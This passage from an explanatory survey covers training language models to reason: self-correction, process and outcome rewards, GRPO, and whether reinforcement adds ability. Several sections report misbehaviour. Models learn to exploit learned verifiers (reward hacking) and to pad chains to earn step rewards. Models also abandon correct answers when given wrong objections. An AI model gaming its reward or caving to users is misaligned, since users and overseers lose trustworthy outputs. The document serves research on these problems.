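Researchers have since combined imitation and reinforcement. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes several such methods, including S²R, which starts with supervised examples of checking and revising, then uses rewards for both final answers and steps. The paper's own method starts with reinforcement on individual steps, which worked better than starting with supervised examples. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) credits reinforcement, not imitation, with making self-correction usable, but S²R doesn't clearly support that view because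 it uses both. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) applies reinforcement to models that write code to reproduce a chart.

### Training a model to keep a right answer

A user or another program may also object to an answer, and the objection may be wrong. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, tested Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B on 327 questions, with objections from 17 sources. When the model was right and the objection wrong, Qwen ended on the right answer 53% of the time and Gemma 25%. When the objection was right and the model wrong, Qwen ended on the right answer 84% of the time and Gemma 93%. The models seem to have given in to most objections, right or wrong.

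Training for accuracy improved the first answers but not this behaviour. When the researchers trained the same models with SCoRe, that did not improve it either. SCoRe trains models to revise their answers after a neutral instruction, so it may not prepare them for a persuasive argument.

In their alternative, the model answers a question and then, in a separate context, argues against its answer even if it seems right. It then returns to its first role, decides whether the objection is valid and gives a final answer. It gets 1 point for a right first answer, usually 1 for a right final answer and 0.4 for judging the objection correctly. It loses 0.5 for abandoning a right answer or for rejecting a valid correction and staying wrong. A model that starts with the right answer gets 2.4 points if it rejects a bad objection, but 0.5 if it accepts the objection and abandons its answer. The objections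 earn no points, so the scoring doesn't encourage the model to weaken them.

Against eleven leading models, Qwen then gave up its right answers an average of 25 percentage points less often than the ordinarily trained versions, and Gemma 36 points less often. Its first answers didn't get worse. Neither voting over many samples nor prompting for self-reflection had achieved this. Both models are small and dated, so stronger ones may need less training to keep their right answers.

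### When a prompt is enough

A developer can test whether a critique prompt is enough by measuring f and s on a few hundred problems with known answers. The prompt is worth using if the model's starting accuracy is clearly below f / (f + s) and the gain is larger than a better first prompt or a vote would give for the same amount of computation. SAT may well pass this test. But self-critique tends to work best on problems like SAT, where it is least needed because a program can check the answer perfectly. It is more useful when a model can check an answer but nobody has written a program to do so, as with some logic puzzles.

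When a prompt to revise corrects many answers but spoils many others, training a small classifier to decide when to revise may be enough, without changing the model's weights. Zhang tried this using signals from the first answer, such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. The classifier can also prevent useful revisions. On a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the classifier eliminated the entire gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records don't establish that all the test problems were new to the classifiers.

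The case for training the model itself is strongest when it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones and no outside check exists. Even then, the experiments don't show that the model lacked the ability to correct itself. Gemini 1.5 Flash could already fix about a tenth of its wrong answers on MATH, and training with SCoRe raised this to 14.5%. The model mainly had trouble judging when to leave an answer alone, and testing a few prompts can't rule out that a different prompt would have helped it do so reliably.

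## How are intermediate steps trained?

Developers can train intermediate steps by having a model imitate written solutions, rewarding individual steps, or rewarding only final answers. DeepSeek-R1 and many later reasoning models learned mainly from rewards for final answers, so a step became more likely when solutions containing it tended to end in a right answer.

### Imitating solutions

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which continues the model's next-token training on worked solutions. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tried it on a DeepMind base model with 70 billion parameters. With five worked examples in its prompt and a majority vote over 96 solutions, the model got 41.5% of GSM8K problems wrong. After fine-tuning on about 7,000 human-written solutions, it got 22.3% wrong.

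Written solutions are expensive. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, therefore had a model produce its own, starting from a handful of examples. Their method repeats four stages:

1. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer for each training problem.
2. A program keeps the chains that end in the right answer.
3. The model tries the failed problems again with the right answer as a hint. The program keeps the chains that now reach it and removes the hint.
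4. The developers fine-tune the original model on all the chains they kept, and the result starts the next round.

The filter in the second stage makes this a simple form of reinforcement learning. If the reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the gradient of the expected reward is the average, over sampled chains, of

r · ∇ log p(chain, answer | question)

Wrong chains have a reward of zero and drop out. What remains is the gradient for fine-tuning on the right ones.

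Without hints, problems that the model never solves would add nothing to its training, and progress would eventually stop. Hints let the model learn from these problems, but it then learns from justifications of a known answer, which may not show how to find one.

Zelikman and colleagues applied STaR to GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters. When prompted with worked examples, GPT-J scored below 1% on adding two-digit numbers. After 16 rounds of STaR, it scored 89.5% on sums of numbers with up to five digits. A version trained on 10,000 sums to answer immediately scored 76.3%, though STaR had more data to learn from because it drew 10,000 sums in every round. On CommonsenseQA, STaR reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J trained to answer immediately and 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times as large.

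The filter never checks the reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a chain that ends in a random guess gets through one time in five.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues measured how often models reach right answers through faulty reasoning. For each of ten models, people read the model's solutions to 200 GSM8K problems it had answered correctly, and marked the first major mistake in each solution, if any.

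Some of the models learned only from final answers, by a method much like STaR, and others learned to imitate the human solutions. The researchers also trained two verifiers, called reward models, that score a solution after each step. The outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer will be right, and the process reward model predicts whether all the steps so far are right. People checked 1,560 solutions to provide labels for the process reward model. The table shows results when each method chose from 96 solutions per problem.

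| What the model learned from | How the answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
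| Human solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With a majority vote, the first two models gave about the same number of wrong answers. But the model trained on final answers reached the right answer through a faulty step on about 15 of every 100 problems, compared with about 9 for the model trained to imitate people.

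The human solutions seem to have mattered more than the human step labels. Among models trained to imitate human solutions, replacing the outcome reward model with the process reward model lowered the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning only from 4.4% to 3.5%. Differences this small are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% in the table would be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both raters found it, and 22.8% if it counted when either rater did.

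The outcome reward model's scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. On GSM8K, a faulty step probably tends to lead to a wrong answer, so detecting faulty steps is a good way to predict the result. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to this dataset.

### Where step labels come from

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to MATH problems. They trained a process reward model on these labels and used it to rank sampled solutions. A solution's score is the product of its step scores, so one bad step can make the whole score low. Ten steps that score 0.95 each give 0.60, while nine that score 0.99 and one that scores 0.10 give 0.09. This method solved 78% of a representative sample of the test problems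 and did significantly better than outcome supervision. The result shows that step scores help to choose between solutions, which is a different use from rewarding the model that writes the solutions.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced human labels with sampling. A model continues from a step several times, and the step's label depends on how often the model reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step's estimated value is 0.75. Using step scores from a verifier trained on these labels as rewards raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

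*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reports using sampling to produce 1.5 million labels from about 12,000 problems. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe how binary search reduces the number of tests needed. If no continuation from the middle of a solution succeeds, the first error is probably in the first half, so the program tests the middle of that half next. A 16-step solution then takes about four tests instead of 16.

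However, a step's value can differ from its correctness. A model can make a mistake, correct it later and still reach the right answer, so a wrong step may get a high value. A sound step may get a low value if the model can't manage what comes next. ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there is none. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gives ProcessBench scores for two verifiers built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The one trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5 out of 100, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored 28.9.

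The human labels are incomplete in another way, because the annotators stopped at the first mistake. The labels therefore say nothing about recovery, which is common in the long chains of reasoning models. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, built a verifier that estimates two probabilities for each step: b, that it breaks sound reasoning, and r, that it repairs an earlier error. If the reasoning was sound with probability v before the step, the probability afterwards is

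v · (1 − b) + (1 − v) · r

For example, if v is 0.2, b is 0.05 and r is 0.8, the score rises to 0.83. A verifier that treated everything after the first mistake as wrong would keep the score low. Compared with an earlier verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, this one improved results by an average of 5.6% in beam search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning.

### What an outcome reward reinforces

GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, doesn't need a verifier for the steps. The model writes a group of solutions to the same question, and each solution gets an advantage:

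advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight solutions are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right solution gets a normalized reward of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If seven of the eight were right, each right solution would get only +0.38 and the wrong one would get −2.65. Each success or failure therefore counts more when it is rarer among the eight solutions.

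If all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training adjusts the weights to increase the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · D

Here A is the advantage, and ρ is the solution's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The clip stops rewarding further changes once ρ is more than ε from 1 in the favoured direction. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference version, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised.

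The value of A is the same for every step in a solution, so training reinforces all the steps in a right solution equally, whether or not they helped. Training can still favour useful steps, because they appear more often in right solutions. The table continues the example of two right solutions in eight, with invented counts.

| Step | In right solutions | In wrong solutions | Sum of advantages |
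|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a result | 2 | 1 | +2.89 |
| Restating the question | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Guessing a value | 1 | 5 | −1.15 |

Roughly, training makes the model more likely to check its work and less likely to guess. It doesn't change how often the model restates the question, because solutions that do so succeed no more often than average. These tendencies hold over many solutions, but in any one group a useless step may appear mostly in correct solutions by luck and be reinforced. Training also reinforces a shortcut if it usually leads to the right answer.

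### Longer solutions and more checking

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. In each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 steps.

R1-Zero's AIME accuracy rose to 77.9%, and voting raised it to 86.7%. Voting over 64 solutions raised the score of GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, only from 9.3% to 13.4%. On MATH, R1-Zero soon reached 90% to 95% on the easier problems, while its accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90%.

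The solutions grew steadily longer, eventually reaching thousands of tokens, although the model was not directly rewarded for length. The developers had some influence on this growth because they limited solutions to 32,768 tokens at first and doubled the limit after step 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped.

Words that suggest checking, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", also became five to seven times as frequent as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as a sudden change in how the model reasons, and includes a solution in which the model interrupts its algebra to start again. But word counts are weak evidence of useful checking, because longer solutions contain more of these words anyway, and "wait" became frequent at about the time the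 developers raised the token limit.

The model might have learned checking from its pretraining text, which included answers written by OpenAI's models. To test this, the developers repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. Such a gain therefore does not require training on output from reasoning models, but the model could still have learned checking from ordinary text, which contains examples of people checking their work.

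### Why DeepSeek set step rewards and tree search aside

The developers of R1 tried process rewards and gave three reasons for abandoning them. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to tell whether a step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, they thought the model would inevitably learn to exploit a learned verifier, which they would then have to keep retraining. They still found process reward models useful for ranking solutions and guiding search, but thought the benefit in large-scale training was too small to justify the extra computation.

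The paper's example of reward hacking comes from a verifier that scored how helpful replies were, not from a process reward model. As training went on, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell. This supports the paper's general concern about learned rewards, but doesn't show how badly a process reward model would do.

They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, using the solutions it found to train both the model and the verifier that guided the search. Text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess game, where the possible moves are well defined, so the developers limited how far the search could extend each partial solution. The search then sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. It also relied on the verifier at every step, and they found it hard to train one good enough to keep improving the model. They present these as their own failures and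 don't claim that the methods can't work.

Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, found a way to use a tree without a separate verifier. Their program starts new branches at the tokens where the model is least certain. The value V of a step is the share of solutions branching from it that end in the right answer, and its reward, before an adjustment for steps shared by many solutions, is

(V − V of the whole tree) + (V − V of the previous step)

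If the share of correct solutions is 40% overall, 50% among those from the previous step, and 75% among those from this step, the reward is (0.75 − 0.40) + (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Qwen2.5-14B averaged 44.5% on six mathematics and programming tests with TreeRL and 41.6% with ordinary outcome rewards. Both methods generated about the same number of tokens, but TreeRL's branches share their beginnings, so it produced 30 solutions per question instead of 16. It therefore used more computation to update the weights, which may explain part of the gain. Its rewards come from checked answers rather than a learned verifier whose errors the model could exploit, but a wrong step is still rewarded if the model usually recovers from it.

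### Imitating a reasoning model

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. The developers trained R1 with both rewards and imitation. They first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, rewritten in a more conversational style. This model scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero, and reinforcement learning raised its score to 74.0%. They then sampled new solutions, kept about 600,000 reasoning examples, and fine-tuned on these and 200,000 examples of other tasks. The reasoning examples were filtered much as in STaR, but on a much larger scale. After a final round of reinforcement learning, R1 scored 79.8%.

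Some of what looks like R1's character comes from this editing. The developers chose the first-person style because users found it more engaging, and they warn that it doesn't mean the model has human-like intelligence.

They also used the 800,000 examples to train smaller models by imitation alone. Qwen2.5-32B reached 72.6% on AIME, compared with 47.0% when they gave the same base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead. Even a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 28.9%. Unlike the textbook solutions that Xiang and colleagues criticise, these examples can include false starts and corrections as well as the path to the answer. A small model can therefore learn to search by copying such examples, though in this case the developers first had to train a large model with rewards.

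In early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters gained little on AIME from reinforcement learning alone. Their solutions became repetitive as they grew longer. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that the method needs a large base model, but Qwen2-Math-7B did improve, which shows that size isn't the only factor. That model had additional training on mathematics, so it probably started out producing correct solutions more often, which gave reinforcement learning more to reinforce.

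### Do step rewards help a small model?

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K with GRPO and varied only the reward. A program compared the calculations in each step with those in the reference solution, and the process reward was the share that matched. The table shows accuracy on all 1,319 test problems and the share of 45 selected solutions with logically sound reasoning.

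| Reward | Accuracy | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (immediate answers) | 33.1% | 56% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% final answer | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% final answer | 49.3% | not reported |

Step rewards raised accuracy by ten points more than outcome rewards did. This advantage is larger than the one in Uesato and colleagues' study, perhaps because a weak model often gets every solution in a group wrong. The model then learns nothing from outcome rewards, but it can still learn from step rewards, which differ between a solution with two right steps and one with none.

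With step rewards alone, only about 10 of the 45 solutions were sound, compared with 18 with outcome rewards and 27 with the 90% mixture. These results contradict the abstract's claim that step rewards also made the reasoning more valid. The model trained on steps alone wrote much longer chains, which sometimes repeated steps or contradicted themselves. The figures are rough because there were only 45 problems, but they don't support the idea that rewarding steps makes a whole chain sound.

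The comparison also gives step rewards more information, since they use a complete written solution while outcome rewards use only one number. Matching a reference can also penalise good reasoning. If the reference adds 3 × 4 and 2 × 4 to get 20, a solution that calculates 5 × 4 is just as good but lacks the expected intermediate results, 12 and 8.

### How models game step rewards

Rewarding a model for the share of its steps that are right gives it an incentive to pad its reasoning. If three of four steps are right, the reward is 0.75. If the program counted repeats, repeating two of the right steps would raise the reward to 5/6, or 0.83, without correcting the error. Palandye and colleagues penalised chains more than one and a half times as long as the reference, but a six-step chain would just escape the penalty if the reference had four steps.

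A learned verifier makes systematic mistakes that are harder to predict, and reinforcement learning favours high-scoring solutions, including those that exploit these mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) therefore argues against using process reward models as the main reward. Its method uses step scores only when the outcome rewards provide no signal, such as when every solution in a group is wrong. This gives the model fewer chances to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

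The risk is smaller when a verifier only ranks finished solutions, because the model that generated them hasn't been trained against it. Search can still select solutions the verifier overrates, as Snell and colleagues found, but these errors don't build up in the model's weights. In their survey, Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models for selection and search, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is much less clear.

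Another approach is to check steps with a program. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), each operation declares what kind of input and output it has, and a program checks that every step conforms. This requires no step labels and avoids using a learned judge, which the model could exploit. But the check can miss errors of meaning, such as adding two prices instead of subtracting them, because the result is still a price.

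### Outcome rewards can train a judge of steps

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that a verifier trained on final answers had learned to judge steps. Fan and colleagues turned this into a training method. Their verifier reads a solution, writes a chain of thought about it, labels each step as right or wrong, and gives a verdict on the whole solution. It earns a reward only if the verdict is right. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token, so it trains the unchecked step labels along with the verdict.

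One example solution claims that 0 raised to a huge power is 1, because any positive integer to the power 0 is 1. A verifier that notices the solution has confused the base with the exponent will correctly reject it. Rewarding that verdict therefore also reinforces the check that led to it.

This training raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2 using only 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong. Without special training for the task, GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9. Writing out the checks seems important. With the same data on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Fan and colleagues' method raised the score from 63.8 to 77.7, while two earlier methods that also learn from final outcomes, but score steps without a written chain of thought, reached only 26.7 and 28.6.

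They also derived a lower bound on how much the chain of thought must reveal about the steps. Let D be whether the solution is right, Y the true step labels, R the network's internal state before it writes anything, and P the verifier's error rate. Then

information about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − H(P) − H(D | Y, R)

H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the verdict before the verifier starts writing, H(P) is the entropy of an error rate of P, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty that would remain if the verifier knew every step label. If H(D | R) is 1 bit, H(P) is 0.47 bits (an error rate of 10%) and H(D | Y, R) is 0.1 bits, the chain must carry at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

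The bound also suggests when the method should fail. If a verifier can guess the verdict from surface features, the first term is small, and the verifier can earn rewards without checking any steps. If right steps don't determine success, the last term is large. This may be why the gains were smaller, averaging between 2.5 and 5.4 points across three models, on tasks where an AI agent uses tools over several turns. On one set of agent tasks, the training lowered a model's score by 3.2 points.

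## Does reinforcement add ability or bring it out?

After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a base model can solve about twice as many competition problems on its first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model couldn't, or just solves more reliably what the base model could already solve in enough attempts. In the small open models that researchers have tested, most of the gain seems to be in reliability. There is also some evidence of new ability, but it depends on how strictly researchers check solutions and how many attempts they allow the base model.

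### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six benchmarks from GSM8K to AIME 2024. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. They found the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures, though the starting models in those tests had already had further training.

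The table shows one training run in more detail. The model is Qwen2.5-7B, and the problems come from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
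| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the test problems, pass@1 rose by 18 points, mostly in the first 150 training steps, and pass@256 fell by five, mostly after that. But when Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, three slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the test problems, and all six did on MATH-500. These leads were at most 1.2 points, so they are better evidence against a general narrowing than for new ability.

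The two models also solved mostly the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

To see whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions, Yue and colleagues measured their perplexity, which is

exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | question, earlier tokens))

for a solution of T tokens. Lower perplexity means that the model finds the text more probable. The base model gave the trained model's solutions perplexities in the lower part of the range for its own, so they looked like solutions it would tend to write. This test covered only two problems. An average over a whole solution can also hide a few improbable tokens, even if the rest of the solution depends on them.

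Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions, and the distilled version scored clearly higher at every k. It seems to have gained methods that the base model lacked. But R1 learned largely through reinforcement learning, so this comparison doesn't establish where those methods first came from.

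### Habits the model needs first

An outcome reward can only reinforce what a model already writes occasionally, so the same training can have very different effects on two base models. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B in the same way on Countdown, which is like the Game of 24 with a different target each time. If the target is 32, for example, a player can combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models did badly at first, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%.

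The researchers looked for four habits in the models' solutions: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed these habits and repeated the reinforcement learning, after which Llama did as well as Qwen or better. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked just as well, whereas Llama scored 30% to 35% when the examples were chains of the same length filled with placeholder text.

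Reinforcement learning then changed how often the model used each habit. When the examples included all four, it made checking and backtracking more common, and setting subgoals and working backwards less common. The model had learned the habits by imitating the examples. Models can also learn them from ordinary text, since Llama improved as much as Qwen after additional pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for these habits. The habits explain why some models gain so much more than others, but the evidence is from one game and two small models. Llama also improved without the habits, so they may be necessary only for large gains.

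### Rewarding at random

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing behaviour, it might work even with the wrong rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

| What earned the reward | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The right answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
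| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing, since a coin flip decided | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | +13.8 |

Part of this comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of reasoning by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its solutions used code, and those were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training, the share using code was about 90% or more, even with random rewards. If the accuracy of each kind of solution had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have added only about eight percentage points to overall accuracy, so something else must have improved too.

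Random rewards shouldn't favour any behaviour on average. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to the clip in GRPO, which limits how far each update can change a probability. Suppose the limit is 20% either way. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 11%, to 1, so the clip only limits its fall, to 0.72. For a token with a probability of 0.1, the clip limits changes equally in both directions, at 0.12 and 0.08. Over many random rewards, the model becomes even more likely to write what it was already likely to write.

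Reinforcing a model's likely behaviour only helps if that behaviour is good. Random rewards hardly helped Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models and sometimes made them worse. The results also depend on the test problems. On AIME 2025, which was released after the training data of all these models, correct rewards had a clear advantage for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the other rewards changed its accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

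This difference suggests that Qwen may have seen some of the older problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards activate memorised answers. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping makes a model's output less varied, but they find that this isn't enough to improve accuracy. They also propose an explanation for gains on problems the model hasn't seen. Whatever the cause, the experiment shows that a large gain on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence of new ability, at least for Qwen models.

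### Learning when to check

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's chains into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking an intermediate result. For each category, they then found a vector (a direction in the base model's activations) that pushes the base model towards that kind of step.

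The base model then wrote the solutions while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, a program used the reasoning model's activations to determine which kind of step should come next and added the matching vector. It did this for roughly 5% to 12% of tokens.

This recovered an average of 76% of the gain over the base model on three mathematics tests for four models trained only by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for four distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation adds new kinds of step. Their conclusion about distillation agrees with Yue and colleagues' result. However, the 11% figure could also mean that a handful of vectors is too crude to reproduce what the distilled models learned.

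The base model can't achieve the 76% alone, because the reasoning model decides where to intervene and the researchers fitted the vectors to the reasoning model's choice of tokens. Someone who can carry out every step of a proof but never knows which step comes next can't prove much. Even if reinforcement learning teaches only the timing, that could determine whether the model solves a problem.

### Right answers by luck

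AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random has a

1 − 0.999^1024 ≈ 64%

chance of naming the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts, which is how many Yue and colleagues' AIME curves go up to. On 30 problems, it would get about 19 right, as many as their trained model solved. Models don't guess evenly, so their chance could be higher or lower, but at this k a right answer is poor evidence of a right solution.

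In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted an attempt as successful only if both its final answer and its chain of thought were correct. They call this measure CoT-pass@k. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They used a smaller reasoning model to judge each chain several times.

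The base model caught up as usual when only final answers counted. When the chains also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which the base model can't have seen in training. The trained model's advantage was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and it had none on Minerva.

Yue and colleagues had also checked for lucky guesses. They removed the AIME 2024 problems that the base model could sometimes guess without written steps, which left 18 of the 30, and the curves changed little. They also read by hand the chains for problems that the 7-billion-parameter base model got right less than 5% of the time. The sample was small, but five of the six clear cases included at least one sound chain.

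Wen and colleagues checked far more chains, but they used a model as the judge, and its mistakes may not affect the base and trained models equally. If the base model finds one sound chain in 1,024 attempts, a single wrongful rejection turns that success into a failure, while a trained model with dozens of sound chains would still succeed. The researchers read cases in which a model had a few right answers but no accepted chains, and they agreed with the judge's objections. The gap on AIME 2025 is still the best evidence that RLVR can extend what a base model solves in mathematics.

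In programming, where lucky answers are rare, Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B kept its lead over its starting model at large k on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The starting model had been distilled from R1, so this is a gain over a distilled model rather than a base model. Yue and colleagues found no such lead for DeepCoder-14B, which also started from a distilled model, so the training recipe may matter more than the kind of starting model.

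### How a reward for answers can improve the chain

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only answers can favour sound reasoning. Let c be the share of chains that are sound, α the chance that a sound chain ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for an unsound one. Under GRPO, the expected advantages are

sound chain: (1 − c) · (α − β) / σ

unsound chain: −c · (α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is larger than β, training makes sound chains more likely. If 10% of chains are sound, α is 90% and β is 5%, a sound chain gets +2.24 on average and an unsound one −0.25.

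Under the same formula, training favours unsound chains if they reach the right answer more often than sound ones do. Training also has no further effect on a question once every answer in its group is right. In Wen and colleagues' repetition of the DAPO training, this was true of most questions after 400 steps. For the typical question of this kind, the judge still found errors in about 30% of the chains that led to the right answer.

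### Longer training and longer chains of steps

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, attributes the negative results to short training. According to Wen and colleagues, it suggests that earlier experiments often trained on a single subject and stopped before the model had begun to explore. It reports new patterns of reasoning after prolonged training, but also some loss of ability as measured by pass@k. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 fell steadily as training went on, which doesn't support the idea that more steps alone are enough. But that run lasted only 450 steps and used only mathematics, so it is the kind of experiment *ProRL* criticises.

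A second explanation for new ability is that training makes a model more reliable at steps it could already sometimes do. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the problem 0.3^5, or 0.24%, of the time. If training raises the rate per step to 70%, the model solves it 17% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with four invented systems of calculation. In one, the model adds groups of letters position by position, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z, so ACZ plus BBC is BDB.

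Researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations and tested them on problems requiring two to five. Before training, the models had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of 60% on that 22.6%. The success rate on a whole problem correlated with the product of the success rates for its steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

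The researchers consider this a new ability because they define ability as solving a problem in a realistic number of attempts. But a model that succeeds 0.24% of the time has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. The starting models may therefore have been able to solve some of the supposedly impossible problems, but only rarely. Most of these models had also been instruction-tuned, so the experiment compares stages of training more than it tests base models.

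Here too, training made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had done well before, while Qwen models mostly kept these abilities. Training on an outcome reward maximises the average reward, which can rise even as a model loses some abilities.

### One token in twenty-five

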